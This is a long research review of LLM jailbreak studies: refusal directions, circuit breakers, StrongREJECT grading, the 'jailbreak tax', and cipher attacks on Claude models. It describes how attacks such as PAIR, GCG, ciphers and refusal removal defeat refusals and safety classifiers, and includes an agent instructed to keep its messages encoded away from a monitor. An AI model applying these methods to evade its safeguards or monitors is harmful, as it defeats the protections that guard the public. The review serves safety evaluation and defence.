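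*HARC* (2026) finds that different attacks affect a model's internal refusal and harmfulness signals differently. A role-play prompt lowered the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal intact. PAIR, which uses a second language model to rewrite requests, lowered the harmfulness signal while the refusal signal remained active. An attack that disguised requests as code lowered both, so the model represented its prompts much like harmless ones. The role-play result resembles competing objectives, and the code result resembles mismatched generalisation. With role play and PAIR, both signals were strong again once the model was writing its answer, but too late to stop it. This fits the evidence that safety training mostly affects how a reply begins.

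The attacks may still have something in common. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Rimsky (2024) extracted a direction from one class of jailbreaks and used it to make other classes less effective.

A monitor can look for the harmfulness signal if an attack leaves it intact. *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* describes one that, on a Qwen2 model, was 75% accurate at detecting harmful requests disguised through persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a dedicated classifier. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) reports a monitor that caught every harmful prompt under a forced-opening attack on a 1.5-billion-weight model, with no false alarms. Using the same signal to restore refusals worked badly. The best settings brought back 71% to 83% of the refusals but also made the model refuse 40% to 50% of harmless requests. A monitor that reads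 only the prompt also has little harmfulness signal to detect in disguises such as the code attack.

### Circuit breakers

The circuit breakers that Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024 apply the same insight to training, by disrupting the internal states in which a model writes a harmful answer. During training, the researchers ran harmful answers through both the original model and the model in training, and compared their activations, h₀ and h:

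L = max(0, cos(h, h₀))

The cosine is 1 when the two sets of activations point the same way, and L reaches zero once they are at right angles. A second training term keeps activations on ordinary conversations close to their original values. After training, a model that starts a harmful answer tends to produce nonsense or refuse.

The researchers tested two models with plain harmful requests and nine kinds of attack. The average success rate fell from 76.7% to 9.8% for Mistral 7B and from 38.1% to 3.8% for Llama 3 8B. One attack altered the model's internal refusal directions. Its success rate on Llama 3 fell from 91.2% to 8.7%, so removing refusal usually no longer left the model able to answer harmful requests. However, Llama 3 refused 6.2% of a set of ordinary user requests, up from 2.2%.

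These results didn't hold up against stronger attacks. A month later, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) reported a 100% success rate from directly adjusting the numbers that represent the input. Zou and colleagues had measured 15.7% and 9.6% for attacks of this type. No user can type such an input, and Schwinn cautions that the result might not carry over to realistic attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) then reported 100% success on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, with an attack that used reinforcement learning to adapt to the defence. Circuit breakers had made harmful answers harder to get, but not impossible. The 100% figure doesn't measure how accurate those answers were.

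Newer defences use related ideas. *HARC* links the harmfulness and refusal directions, so that a model which represents a request as harmful is more likely to refuse it. *Beyond Surface Alignment* trains a model to refuse even when its refusal direction is removed. Young cites work by Abu Shairah and colleagues in which training on longer, more explanatory refusals cut the success rate of refusal removal from 70–80% to under 10%. Later attacks defeated circuit breakers, so low success rates for existing attacks are weak evidence that any of these newer defences will last.

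### From an edited model to a prompt

Someone using a commercial model through a chat window can send only text, but work on open models gives some reason to think that text can be enough to suppress refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues searched for suffixes that would suppress one of their independent refusal directions. The suffixes greatly reduced it and jailbroke the model 36% of the time, about as often as removing that direction internally. Frontier models also learn from large amounts of text before they learn to refuse, so they may well have a similar separation between refusal and ability. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) provides a little direct evidence from a commercial model. It studied the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, including its response to a prompt that got it to comply partially with a request it refused when asked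 directly.

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, argue against drawing conclusions about prompts from edits to a model's internal state. Prompts consist of separate tokens, so the activations they can produce are isolated points in a continuous space. They prove that pushing a state along a direction gives, with probability one, a state that no prompt can exactly reproduce, just as adding a random decimal to a whole number almost never gives another whole number.

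An attacker needs only behaviour similar to the edited model's, and the proof does not rule that out. The same mathematics implies that two differently worded questions never produce exactly the same activations, yet a model can give both the same answer. The researchers do not establish how close a prompt can bring the activations to an edited state. In their experiment on a model with about a billion weights, prompts containing many examples of compliance overcame refusal, even as the activations moved further from the edited state.

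Their comparison of attacks is stronger evidence. On an ordinary Llama 3 8B, a forced opening word succeeded 92.8% of the time and an internal edit 99.0%. On a version trained to withstand disturbances to its activations, the forced opening never worked, but the edit still succeeded 91.0% of the time. A model can therefore be easy to edit and still resist a particular prompt attack. But the forced opening is only one simple attack, and circuit breakers also did well until someone put more effort into attacking them.

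Arditi and colleagues warn that their findings may not generalise to larger or proprietary models, and gpt-oss-20b is an exception even among open models. Finding a removable refusal direction in a 72-billion-weight model makes it more plausible that a prompt could defeat a frontier model's refusal training, but it doesn't show that such a prompt exists.

The ability scores are even harder to apply to jailbroken models. An edited model receives the question in plain words, while a jailbroken model may have to decode a disguised question or keep playing a role as it answers. That extra work can make the answer worse, as it did in the science test on Claude Opus 4. The edited models show that ability can survive the loss of refusal, but to find out how much survives a particular jailbreak, testers have to run it on the model in question and grade the answers.

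## Attacks that make the answer worse, and how the loss is measured

In 2023 researchers reported jailbreaking GPT-4 43% of the time by translating harmful requests into Scots Gaelic. As an example, they printed the opening of its reply to a request for bomb-making instructions. Bowen, Emmons and colleagues (2024) report in *How to evaluate jailbreak methods* that they repeated the test and got a similar opening. GPT-4 had complied, but the rest of its reply was useless to a bomb-maker. It advised them to plan the project, gather materials, keep the work area clean and test the result.

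The same team found this problem in other published jailbreaks and blamed the way researchers were testing them. They built a new test, StrongREJECT, described in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024).

### Why early tests counted too many successes

Some of the questions used to test jailbreaks were poor. In AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues released with their suffix attack, 24 of the 520 requests were for bomb-making instructions, so one gap in a model's refusals could count as 24 successes. Another set included a question about whether certain symptoms meant cancer, without listing them. A third included one about marijuana edibles, which GPT-4 would discuss without any jailbreak.

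The graders had worse faults. The simplest searched each reply for stock refusal phrases and counted any reply without them as a success, even if it was gibberish. As Souly and colleagues point out, other graders took off points for a disclaimer, which an attacker can ignore, and added points for an improper tone, which doesn't help the attacker.

### Scoring the content of an answer

StrongREJECT has 313 requests in six categories, including violence, disinformation and non-violent crime. The major models refused all of them. Someone with internet access could write an answer to each in about an hour, so graders can check replies and researchers can publish them without revealing much.

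A language model then reads the request and the reply. It decides whether the reply is a refusal and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. The researchers rescale the ratings to run from 0 to 1 and combine them:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, so every refusal scores zero. Suppose the grader gives the Scots Gaelic answer 1 out of 5 for being specific and 2 out of 5 for being convincing. These become 0 and 0.25, and the score is 0.125. A grader that checks only for refusal phrases would give the same answer full marks.

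To check the scores, the researchers paid five people to rate 1,361 replies to 17 jailbreaks and took the median rating for each reply. The table compares several automated graders with these human ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the last column, 1 means the grader ranked the jailbreaks in the same order as the human raters, and a negative number means it tended to reverse the order.

| Grader | Average overstatement | Average error | Agreement on ranking |
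|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 0.484 | 0.580 | −0.394 |
| GPT-4 Judge | 0.208 | 0.262 | 0.157 |
| PAIR's grader | 0.152 | 0.205 | 0.249 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | −0.161 | 0.197 | −0.103 |
| HarmBench | 0.013 | 0.090 | 0.819 |
| StrongREJECT | 0.012 | 0.077 | 0.846 |

The phrase search overstated some jailbreaks more than others and ranked them wrongly, so readers could not correct its scores by subtracting a fixed amount. A researcher who relied on it could have picked out the less useful attacks as the dangerous ones. HarmBench, which another group released at about the same time, did nearly as well as StrongREJECT.

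People rated most of the replies as harmless, so a grader that gives low scores to everything can still have a low average error. OpenAI's moderation tool had an average error of 0.197 overall, but 0.761 on the replies that people considered at least partly harmful. StrongREJECT's error on those replies was 0.196, about a fifth of the scale, so it's better at comparing jailbreaks over many replies than at judging a single answer.

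The researchers then used StrongREJECT to grade 37 jailbreaks. The two best methods, PAIR and PAP, used a language model to write the attack. PAP tries to persuade the target with arguments and misrepresentation. No other method scored above 0.37 against GPT-4o. Many jailbreaks with published success rates near 100% scored below 0.2 on all three models tested. Poor grading may not explain the whole gap, since developers had probably trained newer models against some of the attacks.

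### Attacks that lower ordinary test scores

A low score could mean that the model was still partly refusing, or that it had complied but answered badly. Souly and colleagues separated these possibilities with two experiments.

The researchers first ran the jailbreaks on Dolphin, an open model whose makers had removed its safety training. Dolphin answers harmful requests without a jailbreak, so any fall in its score must come from worse answers. Most of the jailbreaks lowered its score substantially. Those that heavily disguised the request reduced the score to almost nothing because Dolphin couldn't read them, but even asking for a poem before the answer lowered it somewhat.

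In the other experiment, they applied the jailbreaks to harmless questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test. GPT-4o got 75% right without a jailbreak and did worse with nearly all of them. It scored below 15% with every variant of one text encoding. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so many of those replies probably contained no usable answer. In an earlier version of the study, on GPT-4, they left out such replies, and a simple letter-substitution cipher still cut accuracy from 78% to 35%. Each test used only about 170 questions, enough to establish a 43-point loss but too few to detect a small one.

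The jailbreaks that most often avoided a refusal also tended to damage the answers most. Bowen and colleagues call this the willingness-capabilities trade-off. Part of it may come from how they measured willingness, because for this comparison they went back to searching replies for refusal phrases. When a model can't decode a request, its confused reply contains no refusal phrase and so counts as willing. PAIR and PAP were exceptions, with high scores on ordinary models.

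StrongREJECT can still give a high score to an answer that is convincing but wrong. In *Illusory Safety*, Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a version of DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, and got a StrongREJECT score above 93%. When they read the outputs, they found that the model had stopped reasoning and its answers were much worse. They also found that PAIR had turned a question about faking symptoms to get prescription drugs into a vague one about a fictional character who feels overwhelmed. StrongREJECT gave the reply a high score, although the model had answered a different and mostly harmless question. PAIR may therefore have succeeded on the benchmark partly by making questions easier.

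### Teaching a model to refuse arithmetic

A chemist could spot errors that an automated grader misses, but few people are qualified to judge whether a weapon design would work. Even they would need to compare the jailbroken answer with one the same model gave without a jailbreak.

In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided both problems by using harmless questions with known answers. They measured how well a model answered the questions, made it refuse them, jailbroke it and checked its answers again. For example, a model that normally solves school maths problems might learn to refuse all maths. If a jailbreak works, the model will then give a number, which anyone can check.

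They made models refuse in three ways:

- A system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, told the model not to answer questions on a topic. The attacks had to leave this instruction in place.
- Fine-tuning on examples of refusals taught the model to decline the topic.
- A second language model rewrote maths problems to sound dangerous, so that the target's own safety training made it refuse. In the simplest case, adding one and one became adding one bomb and one bomb.

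All three worked fairly well. The system prompt made the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 refuse 99.6% of school maths problems, but the smallest version, with 8 billion weights, refused only 69.5%. Fine-tuning brought both to about 95%. Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's small commercial model of the time, refused 92.8% of the rewritten problems, a set called EvilMath.

Rewriting a problem could itself make it harder, by garbling it or making it strange. To check for this, the researchers rewrote each problem a second time with unicorns, potions and other harmless oddities. They kept a dangerous-sounding problem only if the target model could solve the unicorn version. The largest Llama solved 95.1% of the ordinary school maths problems but only 52.0% of the unicorn problems, so without this check the researchers could have mistaken much of the accuracy lost to rewriting for an effect of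 the jailbreak.

They also checked whether teaching a model to refuse one subject made it worse at others. A small Llama model trained to refuse maths questions scored 84.6% on humanities and social science questions, compared with 83.6% before the training, so the training apparently did no general harm.

The researchers used five sets of questions: EvilMath, UnicornMath, 1,000 school maths problems from GSM8K, competition problems at several levels of difficulty from MATH, and 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the biology part of WMDP. WMDP tests knowledge related to weapons of mass destruction but leaves out the most hazardous material.

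### Calculating the tax

Let B be the model's accuracy before anyone taught it to refuse, and J its accuracy when jailbroken. The jailbreak tax is the share of the original accuracy that the jailbreak destroys:

tax = (B − J) / B

If accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, the loss is 20 percentage points, but the tax is 20/80, or 25%. The same 20-point loss from a starting accuracy of 40% would be a tax of 50%. A "25% drop" in a paper could therefore mean a loss of either 25 points or a quarter of the original accuracy.

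J covers only the questions that the jailbroken model answers. If it answers 50 questions out of 100 and gets 30 of them right, J is 60%. An attack that rarely works can therefore have a high J. If the model mostly answers the easier questions, J will be too high. A reply with no answer in the required format also counts as a failed jailbreak, so an attack that often produces nonsense can still have a low measured tax.

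Guessing affects the result too. On the WMDP questions, which have four options, a model that has lost all its knowledge will still get about 25% right. The 70-billion-weight Llama started at 79.2%, so reducing it to pure guessing would give a tax of:

(79.2 − 25) / 79.2 = 68%

On school maths, where a lucky guess is very unlikely, the same total loss of ability would give a tax of nearly 100%. A tax of 60% therefore means close to total failure on WMDP but leaves the model with two-fifths of its ability on school maths.

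### What eight attacks did to accuracy

| Attack | How it works |
|---|---|
| System-prompt jailbreak | Adds an instruction to answer the banned questions |
| Fine-tuning | Trains the model on ordinary answers until it stops refusing |
| Many-shot | Fills the prompt with examples of an AI answering forbidden questions |
| GCG | Adds a computer-generated suffix, as Zou and colleagues did in 2023 |
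| AutoDAN | Evolves a readable prompt that makes agreement more likely |
| MultiJail | Translates the question into Chinese, Serbian or Swahili |
| PAIR | Uses a second model to rewrite the prompt until the target complies |
| TAP | Extends PAIR by exploring a wider range of rewrites |

The first two attacks serve mainly as baselines, and fine-tuning isn't a jailbreak in the sense used here.

The system-prompt jailbreak did not reduce the 70-billion-parameter Llama's accuracy on biology or school maths. This result serves as a control because it shows that the model still had its full ability after learning to refuse, so any loss under another attack came from that attack. Fine-tuning and many-shot jailbreaks preserved most of the model's accuracy.

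PAIR reduced accuracy the most. On school maths, it cut the model's accuracy from 93.9% to about 8%, a relative drop of 91% or 92% (Nikolić and colleagues give both figures). On the hardest competition problems, PAIR cut accuracy by more than 80% relative to the original, and TAP and MultiJail each cut it by more than 40%.

How often an attack got answers was a poor predictor of its tax. GCG and TAP got past refusals about equally often on school maths, but TAP lowered accuracy far more. Many-shot preserved accuracy on biology, but when the refusals came from a system prompt, it got answers to fewer than 20% of the questions, so its low tax there applies only to those questions.

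PAIR does surprisingly badly here given how well it does on StrongREJECT, most likely because it changes the question. A reply to an open-ended request can look specific and convincing even if the request has drifted, but changing one number in a maths problem changes the answer. Nikolić and colleagues anticipated this and, to try to prevent it, told PAIR to change only the text around the question. TAP still caused large losses with a similar instruction, so either the instruction didn't fully work or the surrounding story distracted the model.

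Some failures were errors of reasoning. One problem compared the earnings of two smugglers after a series of pay rises, and the right answer was 20 kilograms. Under a many-shot attack, the model gave a detailed explanation but misapplied some of the rises and answered 7. A reader who couldn't do the calculation would have had no reason to doubt that answer.

The losses persisted when the refusals came from fine-tuning. They were smaller in the most realistic test, which used Claude 3.5 Haiku with its own safety training. PAIR and TAP got answers to more than 99% of the dangerous-sounding problems, and the worst loss of accuracy from any attack was 26%. Both the model and the questions differed from those in the Llama tests, so the more realistic refusals may not be why the losses were smaller. The 92% loss came from a model following a system prompt to refuse schoolwork, and jailbreaks in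 general shouldn't be expected to cause a loss that large.

Nikolić and colleagues also found that the tax didn't consistently rise with the difficulty of the maths. PAIR and TAP did their worst damage on school problems. The tax wasn't lower for larger models either, when they compared Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights. However, the two larger models were almost equally good at these tasks, scoring 93.9% and 95.1% on school maths, and 44.5% and 45.1% on the hardest competition problems. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about what would happen with a much more able model.

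### Can a defender count on worse answers?

If jailbreaks make a model's answers worse, developers might get some protection without extra work. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which explains the safeguards on Claude Opus 4, says that jailbreaks that substantially reduce a model's capabilities "are unlikely to uplift a threat actor". It describes the company's aim as making it harder to develop jailbreaks that don't degrade the model much.

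A disguise heavy enough to get past a classifier can also confuse the model, and errors compound over a long project. Suppose a project needs ten correct answers, the attacker can't recognise a mistake, and each answer is right or wrong independently. At 80% accuracy, the chance of getting all ten right is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. At 60%, it is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. This 25% relative drop in accuracy cuts the chance of success by a factor of nearly 18. Anthropic expects that a non-expert trying to build a weapon would need dozens of queries over weeks or months, so the effect could be large.

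In its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), Anthropic argued for releasing the model partly because it expected highly effective universal jailbreaks to be publicly available for at most one day in every five to ten. It counted the likely loss of capability from jailbreaking as a further reduction in risk.

Its main evidence came from a public contest in which people attacked an earlier system with eight questions about chemical weapons. Graders awarded points for details that often appear in a helpful-only model's answers. Averaged over the eight questions, successful jailbreaks earned about 69% as many points as the helpful-only model. They scored lower on seven questions and slightly higher on the other (4.8 points against 4.4).

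This is weaker evidence of a tax than it looks. As Anthropic acknowledges, contestants moved on as soon as they reached the passing score, and on most questions the average successful jailbreak was barely above it. Contestants with a reason to continue might have extracted more detail. The points also measure how much detail an answer shares with another model's answers, which isn't quite the same as accuracy.

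The assumption also affected how Anthropic tested its classifiers. For one automated test, the company applied known disguises to 25 harmful biology questions, but left out any disguise that made the questions too complex for a helpful-only model to answer. The classifiers blocked 99.7% of the remaining disguised questions. It's reasonable to ignore attacks that can't produce an answer, but a more capable model might be able to read the disguises that Anthropic left out. Anthropic would then need to repeat the test with those disguises included, even if nobody had invented a new attack.

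### From maths problems to a real attacker

Teaching a model to refuse maths is probably much shallower than a commercial model's safety training. When the refusal came from a system prompt, one added instruction undid it without any loss. Real refusals may take a more disruptive attack to defeat, which would make the tax higher. Real safety training can also affect the answer itself. A model trained to give only general information about dangerous biology might still leave out detail after a jailbreak, but its training gives it no reason to hold back on a maths problem. EvilMath reduces the first difficulty by using the model's own refusals, but the second remains because its questions are still arithmetic.

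How much an error matters also depends on the form of the answer. One error makes a maths answer wrong, but an attacker may still be able to use instructions with one bad step, particularly if the step fails in an obvious way. Nikolić and colleagues suggest that developers give researchers access to models without refusal training, so that the researchers can measure the jailbreak tax on harmful tasks with checkable results, such as computer security tasks.

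The experiments also assume a rather passive attacker. PAIR stops when its judge decides that the target has complied, without checking whether the answer is right. A real attacker could reject a poor answer and try again. Suppose a jailbroken model has a 60% chance of solving each problem on each attempt. Taking the majority of five answers would raise its accuracy to at least 68%. If the model always solves the same 60 problems out of 100 and fails the others, repeated attempts don't help. The single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between these cases.

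An attacker can also try several jailbreaks and keep the best answer. On StrongREJECT, the best single jailbreak scored 0.74 against GPT-4o, but choosing the best answer to each request from all the jailbreaks raised the average to 0.95. However, the automated grader chose those answers, and it gives higher scores to answers that sound specific and convincing. A novice choosing the same way could pick a wrong answer that sounds convincing, while an expert would choose better but probably needs the model less.

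For a developer, the average loss matters less than the smallest loss among the attacks that work. If nine out of ten jailbreaks ruin the answer, attackers will eventually share the one that doesn't. Attacks that caused little loss already existed in 2025. Murphy and colleagues fine-tuned four models, three of them through the commercial services of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and raised their StrongREJECT scores from 6% or less to over 80%. They had seen that the score could mislead, so they read answers from the attacked DeepSeek model and found that they were typically detailed. They recommend that risk assessments assume a model will help with any request at its full ability. This assumption is cautious for a model that people can reach only through a chat window, because they can't fine-tune it.

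The models in both studies are now far behind the best available. GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku all date from 2024, and newer models can follow disguised requests that those models could not. The finding that the jailbreak tax is the same for larger models is the most outdated. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tried ten ways of presenting the question for each attack, kept the best result, and found much smaller losses on stronger Claude models. They advise developers not to rely on the jailbreak tax in a safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough to release.

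## Twenty-eight jailbreaks tested on five Claude models

Many of the losses in the earlier studies occurred because models couldn't understand a disguised question. Zhu and colleagues tested whether stronger models still have this problem, and whether better attacks still cause it. They work at Anthropic, so they could use attacks that academic researchers rarely see. Fifteen of their 28 jailbreaks came from Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report weaknesses. Expert testers at the British and American governments' AI institutes supplied five more, and the other eight were published attacks such as the suffixes from 2023.

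Nineteen of the jailbreaks hide the question in a cipher. Some of the ciphers are simple and well known, while others layer several disguises. The other nine jailbreaks leave the question readable and rely on role play, false instructions or computer-generated strings of text. All 28 are fixed templates, so a short program can wrap any question in them, including a harmless one.

### Five tests and ten ways of asking

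The researchers used five multiple-choice science tests: GPQA Diamond; the biology part of WMDP; ProtocolQA, which asks how to fix a faulty laboratory procedure; CloningScenarios, which asks about multi-step work with DNA; and the questions without images from the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which asks about problems in virology experiments. They used these tests as a stand-in for dangerous biology because attackers had built many of the jailbreaks to get past safeguards against bioweapons.

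The tests covered five Claude models from three lines. Haiku 4.5 belongs to Anthropic's small, cheap line, Sonnet 4 and 4.5 to the middle one, and Opus 4.5 and 4.6 to a larger one. Opus 4.6 was tested both at its ordinary settings and at maximum reasoning effort, for six configurations in all.

The researchers tested each jailbreak by putting the questions to the model in ten formats. One format asks for the answer alone, while others ask the model to reason at length, criticise its first answer or rule out the wrong options. They kept the score from the highest-scoring format, reasoning that a real attacker would also look for the best way to ask. The normal score, without a jailbreak, is also the best from the ten formats.

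Accuracy here means the share of all test questions answered correctly, so a refusal or an unreadable reply counts as a wrong answer. Nikolić and colleagues excluded unanswered questions from their accuracy figures, so the losses in the two studies aren't directly comparable.

### Smaller losses in stronger models

The table averages the scores that Zhu and colleagues published for each test. The jailbroken score is the average over all 28 attacks.

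| Model | Normal score | Jailbroken score | Points lost | Share of normal score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 61.2% | 40.8% | 20.4 | 33.1% |
| Sonnet 4 | 67.9% | 51.9% | 16.0 | 24.3% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 70.2% | 57.3% | 12.8 | 18.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 77.6% | 68.4% | 9.2 | 11.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 77.8% | 68.8% | 8.9 | 11.4% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum effort | 83.6% | 76.5% | 7.1 | 7.7% |

Haiku 4.5 lost 20.4 percentage points, or 33.1% of its normal score. Opus 4.6 at maximum effort lost 7.1 points, or 7.7%. (The last column averages the relative losses on the five tests, so it differs slightly from what the average scores would give.)

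Jailbreaks reduce accuracy more in weak models than in strong ones, and the gap widens after correcting for lucky guesses. On GPQA Diamond, jailbreaks lowered Haiku 4.5's accuracy from 64.6% to 39.1%, a relative loss of 39%. Guessing alone would score about 25%. Subtracting that leaves Haiku with 39.6 points before the jailbreaks and 14.1 after, a loss of 64%. The same correction raises the loss for Opus 4.6 at maximum effort only from 5.5% to 7.6%.

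An attacker cares more about how much ability remains than about the share lost. Opus 4.6 at maximum effort still scored higher on all five tests with a jailbreak than Sonnet 4.5 did without one. At least on questions like these, an attacker would have done better with a jailbroken strong model than with a cooperative weaker one.

The five models differ in safety training as well as ability, and a model that is quicker to recognise an attack might refuse a disguised question it could easily have answered. The two runs of Opus 4.6 make a cleaner comparison because they used the same model. More reasoning cut the relative loss from 11.4% to 7.7%, so at least some of the trend doesn't depend on differences in training.

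Two-thirds of the points that Opus 4.6 lost at maximum effort came from one test, CloningScenarios, where its score fell from 97.0% to 73.2%. Without that test, its average relative loss would be 3.5%. All the normal scores on CloningScenarios are multiples of one thirty-third, so the test evidently had only 33 questions. Maximum effort raised the normal score from 25 correct answers to 32, but the 32 came from a format designed for encoded questions, and these questions weren't encoded. Some of that increase may be luck, in which case the model's true average loss from the jailbreaks was less than 7.7%.

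### Decoding, reasoning and length

A model that receives a question in cipher has to recover the question before it can work on the answer. Suppose a model solves 80% of the questions it can read and guesses the rest from four options. If it decodes half of the questions, its score is:

0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 52.5%

That is a relative loss of 34%. If a stronger model with the same knowledge decodes 95% of them, it scores 77%, a loss of about 3%. The two models in this invented example differ only in how well they decode, yet their losses are close to those measured at the two ends of the table.

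Zhu and colleagues found good evidence that decoding matters this much. They read transcripts from three of the models on GPQA Diamond, and success at decoding correlated closely with success at the task (0.79). Opus 4.5 could read four ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. The stronger models had little trouble with the best-known codes, but a few elaborate ciphers were hard for every model.

Attacks without a cipher reduced Haiku 4.5's performance considerably, but from Sonnet 4 upwards the losses were much smaller, mostly below 10%. The 2023 suffix attack barely reduced performance on any model. An irrelevant string at the end of a question is far easier to ignore than a cipher that conceals the question itself.

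Scores fell more in some subjects than in others, which decoding doesn't explain. The researchers attribute the difference to jailbreaks damaging reasoning more than recall. They estimated how much reasoning each test needs by comparing the model's scores when it answered immediately with its best scores when it reasoned first. Reasoning added 1.1 points on WMDP, where a model mostly either knows the answer or doesn't, and 24.7 points on GPQA Diamond.

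| Test | Points gained by reasoning | Typical length added by a jailbreak (tokens) | Average relative loss, all configurations | Relative loss, Opus 4.6 at maximum effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 1.1 | 1,326 | 12.0% | 2.3% |
| ProtocolQA | 6.8 | 1,297 | 11.6% | 0% |
| VCT | 7.5 | 2,054 | 19.3% | 6.3% |
| CloningScenarios | 17.2 | 15,837 | 24.6% | 24.5% |
| GPQA Diamond | 24.7 | 2,226 | 21.8% | 5.5% |

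For Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 at ordinary settings, losses tended to be larger on tests that need more reasoning (a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 is a perfect match). Haiku 4.5 instead lost 30% to 40% on every test, as one would expect if it often failed before it could start reasoning. The pattern is also weaker for the strongest configuration, Opus 4.6 at maximum effort, which had a rank correlation of 0.6 and lost only 5.5% on GPQA Diamond, less than on VCT.

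Zhu and colleagues call the link with reasoning suggestive, because it rests on five tests that differ in many other ways, including question length. A cipher often turns one letter into several tokens, so a long question grows much more than a short one. The typical jailbreak added nearly 16,000 tokens to a CloningScenarios question and between 1,300 and 2,200 to the others. Ranking the five tests by added length gives the same order as ranking them by average loss, a slightly better match than ranking them by need for reasoning. Five tests are too few to separate the two explanations, and both may be true.

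Comparing jailbreaks gives stronger evidence on length, since there are 28 of them. Those that added more tokens caused larger losses, with a rank correlation of 0.69 overall and 0.85 on GPQA Diamond. The relationship held among the ciphers alone and among the other attacks alone, so it isn't just a result of ciphers being both long and damaging. Once the researchers controlled for length, how strange the text looked to a model made no detectable difference.

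The researchers suggest that decoding and reasoning draw on the same limited capacity, and that small errors then carry through later steps, but they didn't test this. They cite Guo, Sleight and Roger, who found that models can translate a cipher accurately and still reason badly when they have to write their reasoning in it. A jailbreak that disguises only the question may therefore reduce the model's abilities much less than one that must also disguise the model's reasoning.

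### What the benchmark scores leave out

The models answered most of the questions even without a jailbreak, so these scores measure how much performance drops when a question is wrapped in one. They don't show that a jailbreak got a model to answer something it would otherwise have refused. An attack that no longer defeats any refusals could still have a loss near zero because it has no effect on the model. The 2023 suffix attack may be an example, and each such attack lowers the average loss across all 28.

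To misuse a model, someone needs it both to give in to a jailbreak and to work well afterwards. The figures from Zhu and colleagues measure how well a model can work under a jailbreak, so this kind of test can miss large changes in how often models give in. OpenAI reports that, on a fixed set of jailbreaks seeking severely dangerous biology, GPT-5.6 Sol gave a safe response 10.3% of the time and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, did so 98.2% of the time.

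They ran one test with harmful questions, applying each jailbreak to 25 biology prompts that broke Anthropic's rules. They then passed each prompt and the model's reply to the company's current classifier. Their "evasion rate" is the share of these exchanges that the classifier didn't block, so a refusal or a page of nonsense counts as evasion if the classifier lets it through. The classifier may block some exchanges in which the model refused, because it also reads the request, but the evasion rate still doesn't measure how often a harmful answer got past it. With only 25 prompts, each one also changes the rate by four percentage points.

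The classifier blocked most of the jailbreaks nearly every time. One elaborate cipher got between 52% and 92% of exchanges through, depending on the model, but reduced the model's ability by roughly a third. An attack that left the question readable got 84% through on two models and reduced ability by 10% to 14%. An automated attack aimed at the classifiers got 92% to 100% through and reduced ability by less than 5%. The ability figures come from the harmless tests, so nobody in this study measured how often a correct, harmful answer got past the classifier. It is reasonable to infer that such answers would get past, especially with the automated attack, but this assumes that the model complies.

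Refusals can also lower the normal score, which is the baseline for calculating the jailbreak tax. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra 60 multiple-choice questions about practical obstacles to making biological weapons. The model scored 63.3%, or 90.0% if every refusal and partial answer counts as correct. Suppose a jailbreak removed all those refusals and the model then answered 75% of the questions correctly. The calculated jailbreak tax would be negative even if the model's real ability had fallen. Normal scores in the Claude study were high, so this probably did not happen there on a large scale. Anyone repeating the study on a newer, more cautious model would need to compare the jailbroken model with a helpful-only version.

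Multiple-choice questions are easier for a jailbroken model than most real requests, because the model only has to recognise the right answer. Someone seeking instructions for misuse would have no answer options to provide. OpenAI rewrote ProtocolQA's questions without answer options and found that GPT-6 Astra got 41.4% right, or 45.4% with refusals counted as correct. Opus 4.6, an older model, scored about 67% on the multiple-choice version. The two companies' models and methods differ, so the gap doesn't measure how much the options help.

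Five of the ten formats help the model further. In these, the researchers disguised the question but sent the answer options in a second message, in plain text. A model that had decoded only part of the question could use the options to fill in the rest. The format that most often worked best for the strongest configuration also had the model write out the decoded question first. This recovers ability, but it puts the question back into plain language, where an output classifier can read it. The cipher scores therefore apply to an attacker who needs to disguise only the opening message.

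Choosing the best of ten formats also favours lucky results. If a model's true accuracy were 70% with every format, its score on a 33-question test would typically vary by about eight points by chance, and the highest of ten scores would tend to exceed 70%. The normal score is inflated in the same way, so much of the bias should cancel out. The search was still needed, because no format was best in more than 20.2% of the 840 combinations of model, test and jailbreak, and using a single one would have understated the remaining ability by several points for most attacks. An attacker can run the same search on harmless questions with known answers, then use the winning format on a dangerous one.

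### Agents and compounding errors

A misuser who wants a finished piece of work may use the model as an agent, which plans the job, uses tools and carries out many steps by itself. Zhu and colleagues tested nine of their jailbreaks on an internal set of agentic biology research tasks. They used a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6, so refusals should not have affected the result. The model scored 58.6% without a jailbreak and about 35% on average with one, a relative drop of 40%. The researchers report that the same model lost 8% to 15% in single-turn tests.

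At first the agent decoded its instructions once and then did everything in plain text, which a monitor could have read. The researchers therefore told it to keep using the cipher, including in its messages to the other agents it set to work. Even then, only 27.5% to 76.5% of its turns stayed encoded, depending on the cipher. So the 40% loss came from using a disguise that would often have failed. Keeping everything encoded might have increased the loss, while a more skilled attacker might have found a way to adapt the jailbreaks with a smaller loss.

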